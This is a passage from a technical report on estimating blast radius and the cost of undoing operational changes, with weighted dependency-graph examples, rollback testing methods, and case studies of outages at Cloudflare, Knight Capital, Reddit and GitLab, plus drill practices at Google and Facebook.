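This protection works against faults that follow one tenant's requests, but it does much less against an operator's mistake. Suppose an agent takes down two of the eight workers at random. Under fixed pairs, the two belong together in 4 of 28 cases, and 500 tenants then lose service. In the other 24 cases, every tenant keeps at least one worker. The average loss is 500 × 4/28, or about 71 tenants, the same as under shuffle sharding, which only replaces an occasional large loss with a regular small one. A tenant's bad requests, by contrast, always reach both of that tenant's workers,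 so under fixed pairs they cause the large loss every time.

A faulty configuration pushed to all eight workers breaks all 28 pairs, and all 2,000 tenants lose service under either scheme. The correction then has to reach every worker.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites. Cloudflare (2025) describes how engineers turned off an internal testing tool and caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

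Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests in a memory buffer, which the engineers were enlarging from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. They released the larger buffer gradually. The testing tool could not handle it, and because the tool did not affect customer traffic, the engineers turned it off through a separate global configuration system, which sends each change to the entire server fleet within seconds.

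The off-switch made the proxy, the program that handles each request, skip the rule that ran the tests. In the older version of the proxy, later code still tried to read that rule's results and failed because there were none. The bug had existed for many years. Engineers had used the off-switch before and followed the standard procedure this time, but they had never applied it to a rule of this type. The failure affected only customers on the older proxy who also used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules, and almost every request to their sites returned an error.

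If the engineers had filled in an undo-cost record beforehand, they would probably have entered zero for tenants affected and the whole fleet for hosts. A host count is a poor measure of harm, but here it would have been the useful warning, since it shows how many machines could be affected if the zero is wrong.

The change had reached the full network by 08:48, and Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts. Engineers reverted the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The reversal also went to every server, so it affected as many hosts as the change had. It was quick because it used the same fast channel that had spread the fault. In a later post, Cloudflare called near-instant deployment useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Slowing every change would also slow corrections, so an operator who adopts staged configuration still needs a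 fast way to revert changes.

### Reach through the dependency graph

A dependency graph maps which services call which others. A program can find what a change can reach by starting at the changed service and following the links to everything that relies on it. *BTAE* (2026) applies the idea to source code. In its own software, a change to one core file could reach 268 other code elements, while a change to a file at the edge could reach 14. The system requires human review where the reach is largest. However, this method counts code elements rather than tenants, and a plain count gives a rarely used function the same weight as the checkout.

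A weighted count corrects for this. For an action a, it is

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a),

where the sum runs over the services s that the action can reach, w(s) is the traffic weight of a service, and p(s | a) is the probability that the action degrades it. Cai and colleagues use this formula with probabilities from a simulation.

In the payments service, shops directly use checkout, refunds, reports and the dashboard. Checkout, refunds and reports all call the ledger, which stores the payments, and the dashboard calls reports. Checkout also calls a fraud checker. The agent could move the ledger to its standby copy or roll back the fraud checker's configuration. Moving the ledger back would be harder than moving it to the standby, because checkout would have to wait while the operators copied new payments across. The weights are each service's share of the shops' requests, and all the values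 are invented.

| Service | Weight | Probability: move the ledger | Probability: move it back | Probability: roll back the fraud checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Dashboard | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reports | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refunds | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the move to the standby copy,

B = 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.315.

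Moving the ledger back gives a weighted count of 0.525, and rolling back the fraud checker gives 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42. The ledger move reaches four services and the rollback only one, but the rollback has the larger weighted count. The order changes again if the agent also considers the reversal, because the 0.525 for moving the ledger back is higher than the count for either action.

Because the weights add up to 1, B is the expected share of requests that meet a degraded service. An action that is certain to disrupt 1% of traffic and an action with a 1% chance of disrupting all of it both score 0.01, so the record should also state the largest possible reach.

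The result is only as accurate as the dependency graph. If the link from checkout to the ledger were missing, the count for the ledger move would fall from 0.315 to 0.175. Operators can discover links by watching live traffic, and *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) recovered a graph of 20 services and 32 links from three minutes of observation. But the study used a test system built in-house, exercised its paths at a steady rate, and acknowledges that it has no evidence about paths that run rarely. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) found that real dependency graphs change over time and that the traces used to build them (records of requests passing between services) often have many gaps.

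Some dependencies never appear as calls. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026) gives the example of an update to a base image, the operating-system layer under a program, that cut running services off from the network even though no application's code mentioned the image. In another case, engineers rehearsed a database upgrade by checking the data and the speed of reads, but they missed a dependency involving writes because they never replayed any.

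Reversals are especially likely to depend on links missing from the graph. A restore needs the backup store, the deployment tool and somebody's access rights, none of which ordinary customer traffic uses. Cloudflare controls access to its internal tools with its own security products, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. It has since built backup access routes for 18 key services.

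### Simulating the failure

A simulation can remove services from the graph at random, thousands or millions of times, and record how often customers' requests would still succeed. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (Krasnovsky, 2025) tested such predictions on a demonstration web shop with 16 services, 15 of which the experiment could stop. Krasnovsky derived the graph from traces, simulated five million failures at each level of severity, and then stopped services in the running shop and sent it real requests.

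| Share of services stopped | Predicted availability | Measured availability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| 30% | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| 50% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 70% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 17.2% |

The simulation followed the general decline well, but it underestimated request failures when few services failed and overestimated them when most did. A single wrong remediation action usually resembles the first row, where the model predicted that 21.9% of requests would fail and 31.7% did, about 45% more than predicted. Random error was already negligible, so more trials would not help, and the error must come from what the model leaves out. It treats a service as either running or stopped and checks only whether a path to it exists, so it cannot represent a service that is slow, overloaded or returning wrong answers.

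That omission matters for remediation because this model would have predicted no harm from the suspect payments release, which left every service running while errors rose. Cai and colleagues' simulator includes delays and error rates, but they concede that it only approximates production and assumes a complete graph.

### Staged rollouts and past incidents

Operators can also release a change to a few tenants first and watch for faults. If the payments company had released to one cell first, the fault would have reached at most 100 shops before anyone could stop it. According to AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies*, a defect that reaches all systems at once can take several days to correct for every customer.

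A small first stage can miss a fault that affects few tenants. Suppose the release breaks payments only for shops with an unusual tax setting, and ten of the 2,000 have it. If the company assigned shops to cells at random, each of the ten has a 95% chance of being outside the first cell. The chance that all ten are outside it is about

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So the first stage would show no problems three times in five. Choosing the tenants deliberately can improve the odds, though it involves a compromise. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, and for one of its main systems it starts with free customers. This limits the commercial damage, but free customers may not use the features that a change breaks for paying ones.

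Time can hide a fault as well: the faulty code in Google's region-by-region release of 2025 first ran two weeks later.

A change applied in stages can also affect machines outside the current stage. Cloudflare (2025) traces the company's earlier outage, on 18 November 2025, to a change in database permissions that engineers were applying gradually to one cluster. Every five minutes, a query on that cluster produced a file that helps the network recognise automated visitors. On the updated parts of the cluster, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in length. Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a limit of 200 entries and crashed the proxy.

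The gradual rollout made the fault harder to diagnose. While only part of the cluster had the change, good and bad files alternated, so the network recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. The reversal was far larger than the change to the cluster, because engineers had to stop producing the file, distribute an old version worldwide and force the proxy to restart. Most traffic flowed normally by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer control panel, and full recovery took until 17:06.

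Past incidents can supply counts for actions that nobody wants to test. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems, with 832 descriptions of how operators mitigated the fault. An operator could use these reports to see how far configuration errors tend to spread. But companies choose what to publish, and 429 of the reports come from Atlassian. The reports also omit the many similar changes that caused no trouble, so they can show how bad an incident may become but not how likely one is.

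### Amazon's "high blast radius" incidents

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. It also cited new uses of generative AI without established safeguards as a contributing factor. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the later version omitted the reference to AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out, reaching their accounts or seeing prices. CNBC reported that the executive in charge planned "controlled friction" for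 changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies that the incidents involved AWS or that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, but it concedes that its systems allowed the engineer's error to have "broader impact than it should have". The two accounts differ on how far AI was to blame, but both describe a blast radius that was too large. Amazon has an interest in minimising the role of AI, while a line in a draft note is weak evidence that AI caused several outages.

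Neither account gives the number of customers the incidents affected. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites more than 22,000 user reports of a failure early that month, but these count only people who complained to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages. Amazon had used a similar measure in February, when it responded to a Financial Times report about an AWS interruption linked to its coding assistant Kiro by writing that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Many customers try again later or shop elsewhere without complaining, so complaints are a poor substitute for a count of failed requests, which a company can take from its own server logs.

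## Finding untested rollback paths and testing them before release

The undo-cost record for the payments release has no undo failure rate, because nobody has ever reversed a release that changed the stored records. Many engineers would expect this, since they regard rollback paths as some of the least tested parts of any system. A rollback path is everything needed to reverse a release, including the earlier code, the scripts that convert data back and the credentials to run them. The best evidence that these paths are so little tested is indirect, and comes from studies of upgrades and of error handling, which, like rollback, runs only after something else has gone wrong.

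### What studies of errors and upgrades found

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The mistakes were often basic. Some error handlers were empty, and one that took down a cluster of 4,000 machines held only a log message and a "TODO" comment. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

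These figures don't measure how often error handlers fail because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, errors that software handles correctly never become failure reports. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, also counted only seven upgrade failures in Yuan's sample, and collected 123 of their own from eight systems. They define an upgrade failure as one that occurs only during the change from one version to another. It typically happens when one version processes data or messages that the other produced, and both versions may work perfectly alone.

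Two thirds of these failures affected all or most users. Zhang and colleagues could date 112 of them, and 70 of those (63%) were found only after release. The usual test frameworks run one version at a time, so ordinary tests cannot trigger such faults. Four of the eight systems had some upgrade tests, but faults in those four reached release just as often, and in Cassandra almost 80% did. Developers had written the upgrade tests separately from their much larger sets of ordinary tests, and the upgrade tests covered few situations.

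*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs random commands on an old version of a system, upgrades it and compares what the two versions read. In the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase, the tool found 15 previously unknown faults in how the new version reads old data. Six crash the cluster, and four lose or corrupt data. Developers have confirmed eight of the 15 and fixed three.

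In a rollback, the old code has to read what the new code wrote, so rollbacks can fail in similar ways to upgrades. Zhang and colleagues found a fault in Cassandra that blocks both the upgrade and the rollback. If version 3.11.4 holds tables in a certain older format, version 4.0 fails to start, but first it writes log files that 3.11.4 cannot read, so the old version then crashes as well. Han and colleagues retested ten known faults and found that one of them, in HDFS, appears on any downgrade with any data, so any downgrade test would expose it.

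None of these studies measures rollback coverage, the share of an organisation's rollback paths that have run since their last change, and published figures for it are hard to find. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports a rollback success rate for embodied agents, such as robots. When conditions such as sensor noise changed after an upgrade, 79.6% of rollbacks succeeded, with 48 attempts in each repetition of the experiment. But this rate covers only rollbacks that the experimenters tried. The upgrade study may miss successful rollbacks, because an operator who escapes a bad upgrade by downgrading may never report it. The claim is plausible, particularly for changes to stored data, but nobody has shown that rollback code is less tested than other code that rarely runs.

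### Why rollback paths go untested

The most obvious cause is that rollback paths seldom run. Cloudflare's engineers had used their off-switch several times before December 2025, but never on the type of rule that exposed the bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends such switches, because operators facing an unexpected fault need as many ways as possible to change a running system's behaviour. That is a good reason to keep them, but each one adds a rarely used path that needs testing.

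The number of version pairs also grows quickly. A vendor whose customers run ten different versions has 10 × 9 = 90 possible transitions, 45 of them downgrades. But Zhang and colleagues found that testing consecutive versions would expose more than 80% of upgrade failures. If downgrades follow the same pattern, nine tests would expose most of the failures that all 45 would. An online service that wants to reverse yesterday's release usually has only one earlier version to consider.

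A rollback may have to reverse several things together. According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a release can contain program images, configuration files, database schemas (which define how data is laid out) and secrets such as passwords. If each of these four can be in its old or new state, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and 14 of them mix old and new. Reverting only the program produces one of those 14, which the team may never have run.

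According to an article by an AWS engineer, the most common reason for being unable to roll back is a change of protocol, meaning the form in which programs store or exchange data. For example, a release might start compressing data before saving it. The old version has no code for decompressing data, so it cannot read records saved by the new one. Such a change can look minor in a code review, and a test of the new version alone will pass.

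A rollback path can also stop working without any change to the code. Certificates expire, operators replace passwords, and suppliers withdraw old versions of tools. If a rollback redeploys last month's program with last month's database password, the program may be unable to log in. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, recommends a recovery package that records tool versions, feature flags and routing as well as the earlier configuration. It also advises treating rollback as a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore the previous state.

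Testing rollback paths probably earns little credit. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) notes that fast rollback may require additional infrastructure, processes and version control, and customers see none of this unless something breaks. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that compares the data formats of two software versions, ran it on seven systems and found 878 incompatibilities. They then learned that similar free checkers already existed, but these projects had apparently not used them. One Cassandra developer wrote in a bug report that "Our coverage of upgrade scenario is really bad". This is good evidence of neglect but not of its cause, because the study did not survey developers about their priorities.

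### Where rollback gets regular practice

The claim is too broad for teams that release often. Suppose a team deploys ten times a day and reverses 2% of its releases. It then performs

10 × 30 × 0.02 = 6 rollbacks a month,

which is probably more practice than most of its emergency procedures get. Cloudflare's one-minute configuration revert in December 2025 is an example of a reversal that worked.

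DFINITY's *Post Mortem* describes another successful rollback. DFINITY develops a blockchain network that runs on groups of machines called subnets. In March 2024, an upgrade removed some error codes from the software, and two subnets could not restart because their stored history still contained those codes. Engineers submitted proposals to the network to downgrade the subnets, and the old version restored service. The new version had failed during restart, so it had probably written little or nothing that the old version could not read. If it had run normally for a few hours first, the downgrade might have been much harder.

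Frequent rollbacks give a team no practice in restoring data. Slides from a talk by engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, describe an incident that required both (USENIX, 2023). The engineers rolled back the configuration of their web-hosting cluster, but they also had to restore from backup the files that defined the websites. They had stopped the cluster's automated management software at 15:25, but did not understand the full scale of the problem until 16:40. CERN's main site returned at 21:00, and the engineers left further recovery until the next day.

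In a team that deploys daily, redeploying the previous code may be one of the better-tested emergency procedures, but the team may never have reversed a data format change or loaded a production backup. Teams can practice on live systems through production exercises and on saved copies through backup restore tests, but they can test a data format change before releasing it.

### Knight Capital's rollback

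*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made a failing system worse by rolling it back. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The function could no longer stop, but nobody noticed because nobody was using it.

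In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no value that had once switched the function on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent out orders without limit.

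While searching for the cause, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. According to the SEC, this "worsened the problem". The old code was still on those servers and customers' orders still arrived with the flag set, so Power Peg started there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order doesn't say when staff uninstalled the code, so it doesn't show how much the rollback added to the loss.

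The rollback succeeded in the narrow sense that it returned the servers to their earlier code. But that code had been faulty since 2005, and incoming orders still used the flag in its new sense. Knight could have discovered this with a test that installed the new code on one server, removed it and kept sending flagged orders. The SEC points to simpler precautions. A second check of the installation could have found the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have found the broken counter. Before the market opened that day, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails about a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

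### Reddit's Kubernetes upgrade

Reddit's outage of 14 March 2023 ended with a restore. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — the Pi-Day outage (Reddit, 2023)*, a lesson on a training site, describes it second-hand, based on the company's post-mortem. Reddit was upgrading its oldest cluster from version 1.23 to 1.24 of Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The upgrade removed an old label from some of the machines. The cluster's network software used that label to find the machines that distributed its routes, so it found none, and networking failed throughout the cluster.

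The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages* reports that the outage lasted 314 minutes and that its cause was very difficult to pinpoint. The engineers had to choose between looking for a repair on the spot and starting a lengthy restore, and eventually restored the cluster from a backup. Rehearsing on a standard test cluster might not have prevented the outage, because a network configuration from several years earlier depended on the old label. The engineers would have needed to rehearse on a copy of that particular cluster.

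### A dated inventory of rollback paths

Testing begins with a list of every rollback path, including when each last ran successfully and what has changed since. Here is an example for the payments service, with invented entries.

| Path | Last successful run | Changed since then | Standing for the new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert a configuration value | Yesterday, in production | Nothing | Tested |
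| Redeploy the previous code | 4 days ago, in production | Format of stored records | Untested |
| Switch off a feature | 5 months ago, in production | Two new kinds of feature | Tested for older kinds only |
| Load an earlier database copy | 14 months ago, in a test cell | Database version and access keys | Untested |
| Convert records back to the old format | Never | Not applicable | Untested |

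Redeploying the previous code has the second most recent date in the table but is untested for this release, because the old code has never read the new records. Power Peg shows why the third column matters, since the function worked until Knight moved the counter.

The dates should come from logs of actual runs. Zhang and colleagues quote a developer of Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, who discovered that the project's upgrade test had been skipping certain versions by mistake. The list should also have separate entries for different kinds of change. If Cloudflare had kept a single entry for its off-switch, it would have listed the switch as well tested on the morning it failed.

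### One new field, two upgrades and a downgrade

The central test is to upgrade, write new data, downgrade, read the data back and upgrade again. Suppose the old version stores an amount and a status in each payment record. The payments release adds a tip field, and the new version sums the amount and the tip to get the total.

The first upgrade may fail immediately if the new version requires every record to have a tip, because it will reject all the payments that the old version stored. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in HBase 2.3.3, which added a required time field to one of its data formats. An upgraded machine crashed when it read data from version 2.2.0, which had no such field. The usual fix is to make the new field optional, so a missing tip in the payments example would count as zero.

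With that corrected, the test continues with a payment of £20 and a tip of £3.

| Step | Version running | Action | Total it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Saves the payment | £23 |
| 2 | Old, after the downgrade | Reads the payment | £20 |
| 3 | Old | Marks it as settled and saves it again | £20 |
| 4 | New, after the second upgrade | Reads the payment | £20 |

No step produces an error message. In step 2 the tip is still in the record, although the old version ignores it. In step 3 the old version saves only the fields it recognises, which erases the tip. A test that compares the final total with the original £23 would catch this, but a test that looks only for crashes would miss it. The second upgrade makes the loss visible, and it is realistic because a team that rolls back a release will usually fix it and release it again.

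AWS typically designs its software to keep unknown fields when it saves a record. If the old payments code did this, step 4 would report £23. But step 2 would still report £20, because the old code would preserve the unknown field without using it. A shop that refunded the customer at that point would return £3 too little.

AWS deals with such cases by splitting the change into two releases. The first, which it calls Prepare, can read the new format but doesn't write it. In the payments service, Prepare would include tips in totals and refunds but wouldn't accept them yet. The second release, Activate, starts writing them. If Activate goes wrong, operators roll back to Prepare, which handles tips correctly. They can't safely go back any further, so AWS usually waits a few days between the two releases.

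The method depends on Prepare reaching every server. Some deployment tools report success when only a minimum number of servers have the new version, so AWS checks every server. A server that missed Prepare would misread the new data, much as Knight's eighth server misread the flag. The code for reading the old format must also stay until a separate job has rewritten every old record. Rollback is then faster and loses less data. If the payments company had split its suspect release this way, the operators could have skipped the 12-minute database reload and kept the 13,400 payments that a restore would delete.

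One payment with one tip is too little test data. Han and colleagues describe a Cassandra fault that appeared only if a user had deleted the last column of a table and a row ended exactly at the edge of an internal block. After the upgrade, a request for one row returned two. A team can start by running its existing tests across two versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that existing tests contain the operations needed to trigger more than 70% of upgrade failures, though their own tool reproduced only five of 15 known failures.

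Generating data automatically can test more cases but takes more time and work. Han and colleagues ran each configuration of their tool for 24 hours at a time, and estimate that adapting it to a new system takes a graduate student two weeks. They evaluated it only on small clusters that shut down completely for the upgrade, so a test that finds no problems is weak evidence that a gradual release is safe.

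### Mixed versions under load

During a gradual release, old and new versions run side by side, and tips can disappear without any rollback. Suppose half the hosts in a cell have the new version, and each payment goes through three further updates on hosts chosen at random. If the old version erases unknown fields, the chance that a tip disappears is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

Test environments can hide this problem. AWS describes a change that passed its tests and then caused errors in production because each service in the test environment had only one server, so two versions never ran together. Another test environment had several servers, but engineers deployed to all of them at once to save time. AWS now tests with several servers for each service and the same deployment settings as in production. The extra cost can be modest, since none of the 123 upgrade failures that Zhang and colleagues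 studied needed more than three machines to reproduce.

The AWS procedure, called upgrade-downgrade testing, has three stages. Engineers deploy the change to about half of the servers, then to the rest, and then roll all of them back in the same steps. Simulated traffic uses every function of the service throughout. Each stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once, so a payments service that pays its shops overnight would need three nights or a way to start that job by hand. The procedure ends when every server runs the old version again, so the payments team would have to add the second upgrade to find the missing £3.

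Some faults depend on timing and appear only while the system is busy. AWS describes servers that signal to each other every five seconds to show that they are running. If a release lengthens the interval to ten seconds, servers still on the old version will treat the updated ones as failed and close connections to them. Zhang and colleagues describe a related fault in HDFS. Clients waited 30 seconds for a storage machine to restart, but an upgrade usually took longer. A client that was writing data then marked the machine as permanently bad, which could leave new data with too few copies.

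When a data format changes, AWS generally upgrades the programs that read it before those that write it, and downgrades the writing programs first when rolling back. A script that rolled services back in the same order it upgraded them would leave old versions of the reading programs receiving data in the new format.

Test data must also stay out of production. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. According to the SEC, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

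### Blocking the release

A failed test should block the release automatically, because people about to miss a launch date have a strong motive to explain the failure away. The delay need not be long, since AWS says engineers can typically split an unsafe change into two safe ones. Automatic blocking will sometimes stop a good release, though how often depends on the tool. Zhang and colleagues' tool raised four false alarms while finding 20 real faults, whereas Han and colleagues report a false alarm rate typically below 1%.

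Urgent repairs are the hardest case because customers are without service and can't wait several days for a three-stage test, but skipping every test is dangerous too. Zhang and colleagues recount that a leap-day bug took down Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, on 29 February 2012. Developers deployed an upgrade to fix it, but the upgrade was incompatible with a piece of network software and caused another three-hour outage. A reasonable compromise is to run a short version of the round trip on three machines. Nearly 90% of the upgrade failures in the study occur every time, given the right versions and operations. A single upgrade of a storage system takes seconds or minutes, so there should be time for two upgrades and a downgrade in most emergencies.

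Some changes can't be rolled back. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible effects before a change goes live and applying stricter controls to them. For the payments service, the release could go ahead with a person's approval and an undo-cost record that lists rollback as unavailable. The record would give the recovery time and data loss of a restore instead, so that nobody relies on a rollback.

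### Readiness checks in Amazon EKS

Some platforms now check for obstacles to rollback automatically. AWS's *Best Practices for Cluster Version Rollback* covers Amazon EKS, a service that runs Kubernetes clusters for customers. Customers can return a cluster's control plane, which manages the worker machines, to its previous version within seven days of an upgrade. EKS first checks the versions of the add-ons it manages, the cluster's API use, the version gap between the control plane and the worker machines, and the cluster's general health.

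The EKS checks don't cover customer-managed add-ons, custom controllers or the applications that run on the cluster. A release that lost every tip in the payments service could pass all of them. The results also apply only to the moment when the checks ran, so a later change can still cause problems. In an undo-cost record, a passed check is closer to an estimate than a measurement, because EKS looks for known obstacles without carrying out the rollback.

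Rollback time also varies widely. On clusters where AWS manages the worker machines too, replacing those machines can take longer than any other part of the rollback. The default time limit is 12 hours, and a setting that forbids any disruption to the machines can block the rollback indefinitely. In other clusters, customers must generally roll back the workers themselves before rolling back the control plane. Many customers manage their clusters through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds infrastructure from a template. If an update fails, CloudFormation can return to the earlier template, but this does not roll back the cluster's Kubernetes version. An operator who sees that the tool's "rollback" has finished could easily assume that the Kubernetes version was rolled back too.

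AWS advises customers to look at the readiness checks immediately after an upgrade and to avoid features that exist only in the new version until they are confident in it. It also suggests upgrading the control plane first and leaving the workers on the old version for a while, which removes one obstacle to rolling back. The inventory entry for this rollback path needs an expiry date as well as the date of its last run. After the seventh day, operators would presumably have to build another cluster or restore one from a backup to reverse the upgrade, and they would need a new undo-cost record for that.

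## Measuring restore time in game days and chaos experiments

Measuring how long a reversal takes requires carrying it out and timing it. A rollback drill does this with a real or staged change and checks the result. The measurements can then replace the declared and estimated values in an undo-cost record. Without drills, an organisation may first learn its restore time during an outage, as GitLab did in January 2017.

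### GitLab's 18-hour restore

A GitLab engineer meant to clear the data directory on the standby database server but ran the command while logged in to the primary. The command deleted about 300 GB before the engineer stopped it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) lists four procedures that might have supplied a copy of the data.

| Procedure | State that night |
|---|---|
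| Daily database export | No files. The export program was too old for the database and stopped with an error, and the mail system rejected the warning e-mails |
| Daily disk snapshots | Never switched on for the database servers, because staff assumed the other backups were enough |
| Continuous copying to a standby server | Broken since that evening, and engineers had already wiped the standby to rebuild it |
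| Daily snapshot for the test environment | Working, but the newest scheduled copy was almost 24 hours old |

GitLab restored a six-hour-old snapshot that existed only because an engineer had wanted a fresh copy for a load test. Copying the data back to production took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap disks, which the cloud provider limited to about 60 megabits per second. The test copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other programs of events, so engineers had to recover those separately. They finished at about 18:00 the next day. GitLab estimates that it lost 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

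Trying to load an export would have revealed that no exports existed. Timing a copy of a tenth of the data would have taken under two hours and exposed the slow disks. GitLab explains that nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for it. GitLab then began taking hourly snapshots and planned automated restore tests.

### The drill procedure

Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* recommends first defining a test's scope and its objectives, such as validating the RTO and RPO. A full rollback drill has seven steps.

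1. Write down the expected recovery time and data loss. Without a prior figure, almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards.
2. Choose the scope, including which cell to use, how much data to load and whether the tenants are real or simulated.
3. Set stop conditions, and name a person who can end the drill.
4. Make the faulty change and start the clock. Log when errors first appear, when an alarm fires and when someone approves the reversal.
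5. Reverse the change with the tools and access rights that staff would have in an incident.
6. Verify the service and the data separately.
7. Record every manual step, including any that the operations manual leaves out.

Teams often start timing when somebody enters the undo command, which leaves out the time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. They need to log both the time of the faulty change and the time of the first errors, because data loss is measured from the change and recovery time from the first errors.

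Test payments can show that the service works, but not whether records are missing. To find missing records, the team needs to compare the restored database with an independent log of the payments it sent.

### What each type of exercise can measure

In a game day, staff handle a staged failure at a scheduled time. A chaos experiment injects a fault within set limits to test a stated expectation about the system. An automated restore test loads a backup without staff.

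| Exercise | Can measure | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Game day | Every stage of recovery, including noticing and deciding | Variation between attempts, because game days are expensive to repeat |
| Chaos experiment | Whether the service tolerates a fault, and how many users the fault harms | Time to restore data |
| Automated restore test | Whether a backup loads, and how long loading takes | Noticing, deciding and the return of live traffic |

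A game day is therefore the best setting for a full rollback drill. The other two can supply individual values more often and with less effort.

### Google's disaster recovery tests

Google's reliability engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) programme in 2006. It began with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes the later form, an annual event that occupies hundreds of staff for several days. The testers break live systems and prevent key experts and managers from helping.

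In one exercise, testers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by taking down a data centre. Some teams tried to move their services to their office workstations, but the testers had disconnected the headquarters as well. The shutdown also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. An internal approvals system moved to another site successfully, but it was useless because all the critical approvers were at headquarters and only they could change who the approvers were.

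Repeating the exercise helped. In the first, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. In another test, a data centre running on generators needed a large amount of diesel. Staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they found an employee willing to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

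The article is good evidence that recoveries depend on steps nobody has written down, but it gives no recovery times or other figures for another company to compare with its own.

### Facebook's traffic drains

Facebook did publish times. *Maelstrom*, a 2018 OSDI paper by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes the system that moved traffic out of failing data centres. Several times a week, Facebook ran drain tests, which emptied a healthy data centre of live traffic and then brought the traffic back. Each test used the data centre tested least recently. Every quarter, a stricter "storm test" also stopped data replication and isolated the data centre from the network.

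An operator reverses a drain by bringing the traffic back. In one real disaster, Facebook drained its main web traffic in 10 minutes but took 50 minutes to restore it. Draining all services took 110 minutes and restoring them took two hours. Restoring was slower because all the traffic was going to a single data centre with cold caches, which means its fast memory did not yet hold the data users request most. A team that timed only the drain would have underestimated the undo time for web traffic by a factor of five.

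Drain test times also varied between services, with one data store taking 3 minutes and a messaging service taking 61. During later drains, Facebook's system compared each task's duration with the 75th percentile of earlier runs and alerted an operator if the task seemed stuck.

Drain tests measure how long it takes to move traffic and switch between live copies of data. They don't rebuild a database from a backup, so they could not have measured the 12-minute reload time in the payments example.

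### Netflix's experiments on live users

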